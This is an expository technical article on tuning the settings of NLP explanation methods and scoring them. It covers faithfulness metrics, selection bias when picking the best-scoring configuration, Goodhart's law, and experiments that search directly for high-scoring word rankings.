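# Tuning explanation methods on validation data: the risk of optimising explanation scores and whether tuned settings transfer across language models

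## What explanation methods let the user choose, and how the results are scored

An explanation method is a procedure for finding which parts of an input, a model or its training data produced a given output. Researchers use these methods to check whether a language model reached a right answer for a sensible reason. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained the decisions of a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts, but the explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject.

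Explanation methods have settings, called hyperparameters, that the user fixes before running the method, such as how many samples to draw or what to put in place of a removed word. A configuration is one complete choice of all the settings. Two configurations of the same method can rank the words of the same text differently, and usually nobody knows which ranking is right. Users often try many configurations and keep the one that scores best on an automatic measure of explanation quality. The questions here are how far to trust that score and whether the chosen configuration still works on a different language model.

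### Tokens and attributions

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the language model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. An attribution is an explanation that gives each part a number for its importance. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the term input attribution when the parts are the input's tokens. All the methods in this section are input attribution methods.

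In this example, a model gives the film review "Slow start but superb acting" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Each of the five words is one token. The table lists the probability of "positive" for the whole review and for shortened versions of it. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Text | Probability | Text | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow start but superb acting | 0.90 | Slow start acting | 0.20 |
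| start but superb acting | 0.96 | Slow start but | 0.25 |
| Slow but superb acting | 0.91 | but superb | 0.85 |
| Slow start superb acting | 0.80 | superb acting | 0.97 |
| Slow start but acting | 0.35 | Slow start | 0.15 |
| Slow start but superb | 0.84 | superb | 0.95 |
| but superb acting | 0.93 | Slow | 0.10 |
| Slow superb acting | 0.88 | (no words) | 0.50 |

### Five methods and their settings

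**Occlusion** removes a piece of the text and records how far the model's confidence falls. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure (2016)* proposed erasing words, phrases and units inside the network as a general way to study language models. In the review, removing one word at a time gives "superb" an attribution of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, "but" 0.10, "acting" 0.06, "start" −0.01 and "slow" −0.06. The main setting is the window size, which is the number of neighbouring tokens removed at once. If a window of two moves along one word at a time, each word's attribution can be the average fall across the windows that contain it. "Superb" then gets 0.675, "acting" 0.65 and "but" 0.36, so "acting" overtakes "but" as the second most important word. The user also chooses how to remove a word. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, delete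 it outright, and list the alternatives of replacing it with an unknown-word marker, a mask marker, an embedding of zeros or a substitute word from another model.

**LIME** makes many copies of the review, each with a random selection of words missing, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which words are present, and each word's coefficient is its attribution. The fit gives more weight to copies close to the original. A copy at distance $D$ gets the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A narrow kernel makes the fit depend on copies that lack only a word or two, while a wide one treats nearly all copies alike. The user chooses the number of samples, the kernel width, the distance measure (Ribeiro and colleagues give cosine distance as an example for text) and how many words the explanation may contain.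 The effect of the kernel width depends on the distance measure. For example, *o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025), a tool for tuning explanation methods, searches over widths of 450 and 750 and over Euclidean and cosine distance. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so both widths give every copy a weight of almost exactly 1 when it is used, which makes the two configurations practically equivalent.

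**SHAP** borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. For each word, SHAP averages the change in output when the word joins a group of other words, over all possible groups. If $F$ is the set of $L$ words and $f(S)$ the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present, the attribution of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(L-|S|-1)!}{L!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

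"Superb" adds 0.45 to the empty text, 0.60 to "Slow start acting" and 0.55 to the other four words together. These are three of the sixteen differences in its weighted average, and their weights are 1/5, 1/20 and 1/5. The full sum is infeasible to compute for longer texts. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, uses film reviews with an average of 774 tokens, and the number of subsets of 774 tokens has 233 digits. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced Kernel SHAP, which avoids the full sum by fitting a weighted linear formula to a sample of subsets, much as LIME does. The paper derives the one weighting under which the coefficients are Shapley values, so the user doesn't have to choose a kernel width. The user still chooses the number of samples and how to fill the places of absent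 words.

**Integrated gradients** needs access to the inside of the model. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly. The method starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for "no information", moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

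In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. The main settings are the baseline and the number of steps. For text, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline, though they acknowledge that it doesn't correspond to any valid text. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The attributions should add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. If the review model gives the input 0.90 and the baseline 0.50, the attributions of the five words should add up to 0.40, and a total far from that suggests too few steps.

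**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from the model's output score and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer it divides the score ("relevance") among the units below in proportion to what they contributed. *AttnLRP (2024)* extended the method to the attention layers of transformers, the layers in which a language model combines information from different tokens. *HiLRP (2026)*, a paper on image transformers, gives a rule for ordinary layers. Let $c_{ij}$ be the contribution of input $j$ to unit $i$: the value of the input times the weight that connects the two, and times a further $1+\gamma$ if that weight is positive. Input $j$ then collects its share of the relevance $R_i$ of every unit it feeds:

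$$R_j=\sum_i \frac{c_{ij}}{\epsilon+\sum_k c_{ik}}\,R_i .$$

Epsilon is a small number that prevents division by something close to zero. Gamma gives extra weight to positive contributions. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 received +3 from one input, through a positive weight, and −2 from another, through a negative weight. With gamma at 0 and a negligible epsilon, the inputs get relevances of 3 and −2. With gamma at 0.25, they get about 2.14 and −1.14, and as gamma grows they approach 1 and 0. With gamma at 0 and epsilon at 0.5, they get 2 and about −1.33, so a third of the relevance is lost.

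For image models, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports that gamma is commonly set to 0.25 and that values up to 0.01 located objects poorly. This advice does not carry over directly to text. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain epsilon rule, which is equivalent to setting gamma to 0, and notes that this rule works well for language, while other rules work better for convolutional image models.

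The number of samples and the number of steps control precision. Increasing either brings the result closer to a definite target but takes more computing time. For integrated gradients, the user can check the sum of the attributions without any quality score. Window size, kernel width, baseline, replacement and gamma change the target itself. More computing can't show which choices are correct, so people most need an outside criterion for these settings.

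### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual criterion comes from removing words again, this time to test the explanation. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to its original answer, and $r$ for the words that the explanation ranks highest. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the top-ranked words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, and lower is better. One-word occlusion ranked "superb" and "but" highest. Removing them leaves "Slow start acting", so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Keeping only them leaves "but superb", so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Two-word occlusion ranked "superb" and "acting" highest, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65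 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.97 = −0.07. The negative value means the model is more confident given those two words than given the whole review.

Why two words, though? To avoid staking everything on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average over several. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl[p(x)-p(x\setminus r_k)\bigr],$$

where $r_0$ is empty and the later $r_k$ contain more and more of the top tokens. The same average exists for sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, whereas Zhou and Shah remove one word at a time until none is left. Word by word, the one-word occlusion ranking takes the review's probability through 0.90, 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.50, for an AOPC of 0.53. The percentages give another figure, and for a text this short it depends on rounding: 0.49 if a fraction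 of a word counts as a whole word, 0.21 if it counts as none. So the score has settings of its own, and two AOPC values are comparable only if the same ones lie behind both.

Papers also differ on whether a higher or lower sufficiency score is better. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, define sufficiency as $1-\max(0,\,p(x)-p(r))$, so that higher is better. The 0.05 above becomes 0.95, and the −0.07 becomes 1 because their version sets negative differences to zero. They then rescale both sufficiency and comprehensiveness by the model's confidence on an input of zeros. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness is correct with the original definition, but with theirs it rewards explanations for leaving out what the model needs. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the field's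 formulas and found similar inconsistencies, with the same term used for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

Zhao and Aletras criticised deleting whole words because it treats all the top words alike, however much their attributions differ, and produces texts unlike anything in the model's training data. Their replacements, Soft-NC (soft normalised comprehensiveness) and Soft-NS (soft normalised sufficiency), keep every token in place and randomly set some of the numbers in its embedding to zero. The probability of keeping each number equals the token's attribution for Soft-NS and one minus the attribution for Soft-NC. If "superb" has an attribution of 0.8, Soft-NS keeps about 80% of its embedding and Soft-NC keeps about 20%. Both scores depend on the size of the attributions as well as their order, which can introduce a bias discussed with the experiments on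 direct optimisation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

All these scores aim to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well it matches what people marked as the reason. If a reader underlines "superb acting", the two-word occlusion result matches exactly, while the one-word result shares one of the three words picked by either the reader or the method. These matches measure agreement with the reader's idea of a good reason, and the model may well have used "but", which the reader didn't underline.

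DeYoung and colleagues measured both on film reviews, using a classifier built on the language model BERT. Ranking tokens by the model's attention weights agreed better with human markings than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect and random rankings scored 0.259). LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems (2020)* calls it dangerous to confuse the two properties, because a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

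### The tuning loop

Programs that tune explanation methods repeat a short cycle, which Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, describe for their system AutoXAI:

1. A search algorithm proposes a configuration, such as occlusion with a window of two. It may go through a fixed grid, draw at random, or use earlier scores to guess where better ones lie.
2. The explanation method runs with that configuration on a set of examples.
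3. The program scores every explanation on one or more measures.
4. It averages over the examples and combines the measures into one aggregate score, often with weights that the user has chosen.
5. The cycle starts again, until the budget runs out, and the program keeps the configuration with the best aggregate score.

The fourth step can determine which configuration wins, even when the explanations stay the same. On the film review, a window of one wins on comprehensiveness alone, by 0.70 to 0.65. Zhou and Shah subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness, and on that score a window of two wins by 0.72 to 0.65. Adding sufficiency instead, in the form that Zhao and Aletras use before rescaling, gives a tie at 1.65.

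The examples in the loop are validation data, which the user uses to choose a configuration. Test data are examples that the user sets aside and uses once, to judge that choice. DeYoung and colleagues divided their film reviews into 1,600 for training the classifier, 200 for validation and 200 for testing, and for nearly all their datasets they made sure that no source document appears in more than one part. A user can easily lose this separation by comparing five configurations on the test reviews and reporting the best, because the test reviews then serve as validation data too.

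### What sets this apart from tuning a classifier

Engineers tune classifiers with the same loop, but they score a classifier against labels. People decided which film reviews were positive without consulting the classifier, so its accuracy measures how well it agrees with independent judgements. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and their soft versions need no labels because, as Zhou and Shah observe, they use only the predictions of the model being explained. A practical advantage is that any new unlabelled text can serve as test data.

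The method and the score can therefore also share an error. One-word occlusion gives "superb" its 0.55 by computing 0.90 − 0.35, and the comprehensiveness of removing the single top word is the same subtraction. Suppose the model gives 0.35 to "Slow start but acting" mainly because its training data contained no such broken phrases. The attribution is then too high, the score is too high by the same amount, and testing on a thousand new reviews would not reveal the error. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms for a similar reason. They could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of unnatural inputs from those of a faulty model or a faulty explanation method.

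Plausibility scores use external labels, but these record what people found convincing, and what the model used is normally unknown. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because, in typical use, there is no known right answer and so "one has no criteria to tune those hyperparameters".

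## Theory: why the best-scoring configuration is overrated

Suppose a user runs configuration $k$ on $n$ validation examples and the scores average $S_k$. That average has three parts:

$$S_k = Q_k + B_k + N_k .$$

$Q_k$ is true quality, the value the score would have if it measured only faithfulness. $B_k$ is metric bias, the systematic gap between the score and true quality. $N_k$ is sampling noise, which comes from the particular $n$ examples the user drew. It changes with each new set of examples and tends to shrink as $n$ grows, whereas the bias does not depend on $n$.

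Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, make the same distinction between bias and noise for the scores that engineers use to tune classifiers. They argue that low noise matters at least as much as low bias. A score that is always off by 0.1 still ranks the configurations correctly, while an unbiased but noisy score may not. Ranking correctly with a biased score depends on the bias being roughly equal for every configuration, which is doubtful for explanation methods.

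### How much luck adds to the winner's score

If $K$ configurations are equally good and equally biased, only chance separates their scores. Each score is an average over $n$ examples, so for large $n$ it is approximately normal with standard error $s=\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score across examples. Each configuration's random error is then approximately $s$ times a standard normal draw, and the configuration with the largest draw scores best.

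If the draws are independent, the chance that all $K$ fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, $K\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Its mean is

$$c_K = K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\varphi(x)\,dx ,$$

which a computer can evaluate numerically, as *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) shows. On average the winner's score is too high by $c_K\,s$. This overestimate is selection bias.

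For ten configurations $c_K$ is 1.54, and for a hundred it is 2.51, half the expected range of 5.015 listed in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*. With a standard deviation of 0.25 between examples, the standard error is 0.035 for 50 examples and 0.011 for 500. The winner then looks too good by these amounts:

| Configurations tried | $c_K$ | Inflation, 50 examples | Inflation, 500 examples |
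|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.054 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.089 | 0.028 |

DeYoung and colleagues found a gap of 0.058 in comprehensiveness between LIME and attention weights on film reviews. Choosing the best-scoring of ten equally good configurations on 50 examples would produce an apparent gain nearly as large. This gain grows slowly with the number of configurations tried, increasing by 63% between 10 and 100. Using ten times as many examples cuts it by 68%.

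In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in decision analysis. They argue that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, because the selection itself creates the error.

The table assumes that each configuration has its own independent errors. In practice, users normally score all configurations on the same examples, and that helps. A review with one strongly worded sentence may give every configuration a high score, and a rambling one may give them all a low score. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two configurations. Each error can then be written as a shared part plus a private part:

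$$N_k = s\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_k\right).$$

The shared draw $Z_0$ shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect which configuration wins, and it averages to zero. The expected inflation therefore comes only from the private draws $Z_k$ and falls to $\sqrt{1-\rho}\;c_K\,s$. With $\rho=0.8$, the best of 100 configurations on 50 examples scores 0.04 too high on average, instead of 0.09. Drawing fresh examples for each configuration loses this reduction. Methods that sample at random, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, also add separate noise to each configuration's score, which lowers $\rho$.

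### An inflated score and a bad choice

If all 100 configurations are equally good, the winner's score is misleading, but choosing it does no harm because any other choice would have been just as good. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates these two problems, inflation and regret, for businesses that test several versions of a product and adopt the best performer. Inflation is the winner's estimated value minus its true value. Regret is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the one chosen. In the paper's simulations, taking the top scorer was the best way to keep regret low, while corrections for luck helped predict how the winner would perform afterwards.

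With two configurations, the regret from noise can be very small. If the better one leads by $d$ and the errors are independent, the user picks the wrong one with probability $\Phi\bigl(-d/(s\sqrt2)\bigr)$ and then loses $d$. Mistakes become less likely as $d$ grows, so the expected loss peaks when $d$ is about one standard error, at only 0.24 standard errors. With 50 examples and the spread used above, that is less than 0.01.

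Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, re-analysed tuning runs from seven published studies of predictive models. They define overtuning as a final choice that does worse on new data than a configuration the search had earlier ranked first. They left out the runs in which tuning had gained almost nothing, about 38.5% of the total. Of the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning. In about 10%, tuning did harm because the chosen configuration did worse than the default or the first one tried. Overtuning was rarer and milder with more data and repeated cross-validation, and more likely with longer searches, though the effect of search length levelled off.

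Cawley and Talbot show how this happens during a single search. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier on each, step by step. Because they had written the data generator, they could also compute the true error. The average validation error kept falling, but the average true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, as the search began to fit random variation in the sample.

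The number of settings matters too. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that has one setting for all input features with a version that has a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can match the simple one by using the same setting for every feature, so with its best settings it can't do worse. On a heart disease benchmark, it had the better selection score (an error of 37.0 against 42.6) but misclassified 22.8% of the test cases, against 16.7% for the simple version.

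These results concern classifiers, which are retrained for every configuration. Tuning an explanation method does not change the model, and most explanation methods have only a handful of settings, so there is probably less room to overfit to chance patterns in the validation data. But LIME runs the model many times to explain one text, which tempts users to tune on few examples, where scores are noisiest.

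### When the score itself is wrong

Metric bias can make the worse configuration win. Part of a fall in confidence can come from the garbled text that deletion leaves behind, and only the part that comes from lost evidence reflects the quality of the explanation. Suppose that configuration A picks out words that carry evidence, while B more often picks words that hold the sentence together:

| Configuration | Fall from lost evidence | Fall from garbling | Comprehensiveness |
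|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A is actually better by 0.05, but B scores 0.03 higher on average, so more data makes choosing B by mistake more likely. With independent errors and the spread of 0.25 used above, B scores higher 73% of the time on 50 examples, 97% on 500 and practically always on 5,000.

Bias can also make a correct explanation score badly. Zhou and Shah give the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful" and consider a score that checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision. Any one of the three adjectives is enough to keep the decision positive, so an explanation that correctly ranks "great" first fails the test. The same would happen with every text that has such redundant words.

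Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how large the bias can become in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They wrapped a text classifier in a program that recognises shortened texts and changes the confidence only for those. The predictions and explanations for the original film reviews stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness of the attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. This was a deliberate manipulation, and ordinary models will not change their confidence so selectively.

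### What a held-out test set can reveal

The chosen configuration's score on test data is

$$T_k = Q_k + B_k + N'_k ,$$

where $N'_k$ is fresh noise. Luck in the validation set has no influence on it, so the selection bias disappears on average. The gap $S_k-T_k$ equals $N_k-N'_k$, which makes it a direct estimate of how much luck inflated the validation score. Quality and metric bias both cancel out of the gap. In the example above, B would score about 0.35 on the test data as well, and the user would take the agreement as reassurance.

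Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use no hidden labels, so the test only repeats the same measurement on other texts. Detecting $B_k$ requires a different kind of evidence, such as results from a model that experimenters have built to make predictions for a known reason.

In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) studied 5,610 contracts for highway construction in California, where the state usually picks the lowest bid and later learns the true cost from the final payment. Costs exceeded the winning bids by $2.77 billion in total. The statistical model attributed only about 24% of this to systematic underestimation, and the rest to the selection of bids that happened to be too low. When they fitted simulated data using only the winners, the analysis wrongly attributed all of the disappointment to systematic bias. They needed the estimates for the losing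 options too in order to separate the two causes. A user who tunes an explanation method should therefore keep the scores of every configuration, although the metric's bias remains unknown without a true value to compare the scores with, as the final payment provided for the bids.

The test set also has to be kept out of early tuning. Cawley and Talbot describe researchers who choose settings on all their data in a "preliminary study" and only then split the data to measure performance. Even with only two settings to tune, this made the results look better on all thirteen benchmarks than choosing the settings afresh inside each split. The largest difference was on breast cancer data, where the estimated error rate was 26.3% instead of 27.5%.

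### How an aggregate score picks the winner

The weights in an aggregate score add a further source of error. Suppose a user wants explanations that are both faithful and plausible, and gives comprehensiveness and plausibility equal weight:

| Configuration | Comprehensiveness | Plausibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

D wins almost entirely because of its higher plausibility. The two configurations differ by 0.30 in plausibility and by only 0.06 in comprehensiveness, so each point of weight on plausibility counts five times as much. C would win only if comprehensiveness had more than five-sixths of the total weight. The user has set only the weights, but the ranking depends on each weight multiplied by the spread in that score between configurations.

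A common remedy is to rescale each measure so that the worst configuration gets 0 and the best gets 1. The ranking then depends on which configurations are compared. With weights of 0.6 for comprehensiveness and 0.4 for plausibility, C beats D by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding a poor configuration E, with a comprehensiveness of 0.04 and a plausibility of 0.50, widens the range of comprehensiveness and raises D's rescaled value from 0 to 0.8. D then beats C by 0.88 to 0.60, although neither has changed. Rescaling also magnifies noise. If all configurations are equally comprehensive but their measured values differ by 0.01 by chance, rescaling stretches that difference to the full range from 0 to 1.

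Averaging over examples can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a new configuration raises the score by 0.40 on 10 long reviews and lowers it by 0.05 on 40 short ones. The average rises by 0.04, even though four out of five explanations get worse. Someone who needs explanations of short reviews should keep the old configuration. Comparing the two configurations example by example would reveal the difference between long and short reviews, and it requires no new data because the program scored every explanation before averaging.

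### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that this statement covers, and they require different precautions in tuning.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus an error, so selecting for a high measure also selects for a high error. The expected-maximum calculation is a case of this, and it applies to metric bias as well as to noise. If the biases of 100 configurations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest is about 0.05 above the average, and picking the top scorer favours configurations with high bias. Using more examples does not reduce this bias.

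*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the search reaches settings where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Comprehensiveness may track faithfulness well when the explanation method removes one or two words. But a search over window sizes might select thirty-word windows, which leave only fragments of the text, and the model's confidence then reflects how it processes fragments. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. Restricting the search to settings that people have already examined gives some protection.

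*Causal* Goodhart covers interventions that change the measure without changing the goal. Users do this when they tune the score's own settings along with those of the explanation method. In the film review from the previous section, changing the rounding rule raised the AOPC from 0.21 to 0.49, although the explanation stayed the same. The score's settings therefore have to stay fixed during the search.

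*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with different aims, so it does not arise in ordinary automated tuning. It can arise when a supplier must pass an auditor's test of explanation quality, because the supplier's aims differ from the auditor's. The supplier could use a trick like the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built.

The distribution of errors determines whether harder optimisation improves quality by less than the scores suggest or makes it worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a model in which the measure is the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the law is weak, meaning that a higher score still goes with higher quality, but the difference in quality is smaller than it appears. If the goal and the errors both follow power laws and very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, the highest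 scorers tend to be worse than those just below them. For explanation methods, this damage would arise if most configurations had modest biases and a few had enormous ones, for example from a replacement marker that the model has never seen and that wrecks its predictions. A short search may miss those few configurations, but a long one will find them and rank them first.

### When tuning is still worthwhile

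Tuning pays when the real differences between configurations are larger than both errors. For noise, Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original paper, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The gap and the inflation are in standard errors:

| Gap between neighbours | Chance of picking the best | Inflation of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
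| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

With the spread of 0.25 used above, two standard errors is 0.07 on 50 examples and 0.02 on 500. When configurations differ by that much, choosing the top scorer is fairly safe and its score is nearly unbiased. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected score was also the best estimate when the differences were large.

The more configurations are compared, the larger the best one's true lead must be for it to score highest reliably. Suppose one configuration is truly better by 0.02 than 99 others that are equally good, with all scored on the same examples and $\rho=0.8$. With 50 examples, it scores highest only about one time in eight, because noise usually raises the score of at least one of the others by more than 0.02. With 500 examples, it scores highest about nine times in ten.

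Instead of taking the winner's score at face value, Smith and Winkler propose pulling every estimate towards the average with Bayesian statistics. In the version given by Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, true values are normally distributed around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma_Q^2$, the noise has variance $s^2$, and every score has the same bias $\eta$. The best estimate of the quality behind a score $v$ is then

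$$\hat Q=\frac{s^2}{\sigma_Q^2+s^2}\,\mu+\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+s^2}\,(v-\eta).$$

If the configurations average 0.30, the real differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.035 and the bias is zero, the correction lowers a winning score of 0.39 to an estimate of 0.36. When all configurations have the same standard error, the correction changes the estimates but not the ranking. It can't remove metric bias, and the value of $\eta$ has to come from outside the scores. If the bias varies between configurations, a user who estimates $\sigma_Q^2$ from the scores will mistake that variation for real differences in quality.

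Under metric bias, the better configuration scores higher only if its lead in quality exceeds any advantage the bias gives its rival. Nobody can check this from the scores, but the type of setting gives a clue. Integrated gradients runs with 20 and 300 steps approximate the same integral, so their biases are probably similar and a clear difference in score is some evidence of a difference in quality. Biases are more likely to differ between occlusion configurations that remove words in different ways. If the score is computed by deleting words, a configuration that also deletes them can win because it matches the score, even if one that inserts a mask token describes the model better.

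## Experiments that optimise the score directly

A program that tunes LIME can choose only among explanations that LIME's settings can produce, which limits how far it can exploit a faulty score. Several researchers have removed this limit by searching through word rankings, altering the model to suit the score, or training the attributions on the objective itself. Their experiments show how far each score can be raised and whether the explanations improve as it rises.

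### Searching for the best ranking of words

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency really measure the quality of an explanation, LIME and SHAP may be unnecessary. Zhou and Shah point out that a program could instead search for the explanation with the highest score. In their terms, an explanation "solves" a score if no other explanation of the same text scores higher.

Two explanation scores can be maximised without a search. The first is whether removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision. The second is the rank correlation between the attributions and the drops in confidence when each word is removed on its own. Zhou and Shah proved that one-word occlusion maximises both. It uses those drops as its attributions, so the correlation is exactly 1. It also ranks first the word whose removal lowers confidence most, which gives the best chance of changing the decision. If a user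 tuned occlusion's window size on either score, no other size would beat a window of one word on any model or data, so the result would reveal nothing about the model.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do need a search when they average over every number of removed words. Both depend only on the order of the words, but a text of 19 words, the average length in the experiment, has about $1.2\times10^{17}$ possible orders. What makes the search feasible is that the score is a sum with one term per rank. Let $r_l$ be the $l$ top-ranked words of a text with $L$ words. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels the confidence on the full text and leaves

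$$\Delta=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[p(r_l)-p(x\setminus r_l)\bigr].$$

Each term depends only on which words are in the top $l$, so a program can score the beginning of a ranking before it has decided on the rest. The beam search works as follows:

1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Extend every ranking in the pool by each word that it does not yet contain.
3. Add the new term to the running total of each extended ranking.
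4. Keep the $B$ rankings with the highest totals and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the rankings contain all the words, and return the best one.

In the film review "Slow start but superb acting", ranking "superb" first adds 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60 to the total. Ranking "acting" second adds 0.97 − 0.25 = 0.72, whereas ranking "but" second adds 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. With a beam of $B=1$, the program would drop the ranking that continues with "but". A wider beam can keep it, in case the weaker beginning leads to a better total. For 19 words and a beam of 100, the program scores at most 15,661 partial rankings.

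Zhou and Shah ran this search on sentences from film reviews, using a version of RoBERTa that classifies them as positive or negative. The searched rankings averaged 0.720 on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of the usual methods. Occlusion, which is optimal for the two simpler scores, reached only 0.469. Even with a beam size of one, the search scored 0.697, and it took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME.

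The search estimates the highest score that tuning could reach. The score barely rose in the last steps of widening the beam to 100, so 0.720 is probably close to the maximum, and better settings could add little more than 0.07 to LIME's average on this model and these sentences. The search also separates the two errors described in the theory. Luck in the choice of examples can't inflate the winning score, because the search picks a ranking for each sentence individually and deleting the same words always gives the same result. Any fault in the searched rankings must therefore come from metric bias.

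### Tests for overfitting to the score

Zhou and Shah first scored the searched rankings on four measures that the search had not used. The searched rankings did best on one of them, the share of words that must be removed, starting with the top-ranked, before the model's decision changes (25.2%, against 28.1% for LIME). This is a weak check, because it runs the model on the same series of shortened texts as comprehensiveness. Removing the top-ranked word in the searched rankings changed the decision in 25.0% of sentences, slightly less often than for LIME (25.5%) and occlusion (26.4%). The searched rankings also had a much lower correlation with the effects of one-word removals than LIME did (0.438 against 0.527).

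The fourth measure adds words from the least to the most important and checks whether the model's confidence rises steadily. Random explanations scored best, at 0.599. Zhou and Shah rightly reject this measure, because a correct ranking puts words that count against the prediction at the bottom, so confidence should fall before it rises.

They next looked for a subtler kind of overfitting. A word might rank high because removing it happens to confuse the model in one fragment, although it matters little elsewhere. Such a ranking should score much worse after a small change. They added random noise to the ranks, with a standard deviation of up to four ranks. At the maximum, neighbouring words swap places 43% of the time and words ten ranks apart about 4% of the time. The searched rankings lost comprehensiveness slightly faster than the others but were still the best, so their high score is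 not fragile. This test can't show that the score itself is right, because it also measures the noisy rankings by deleting words.

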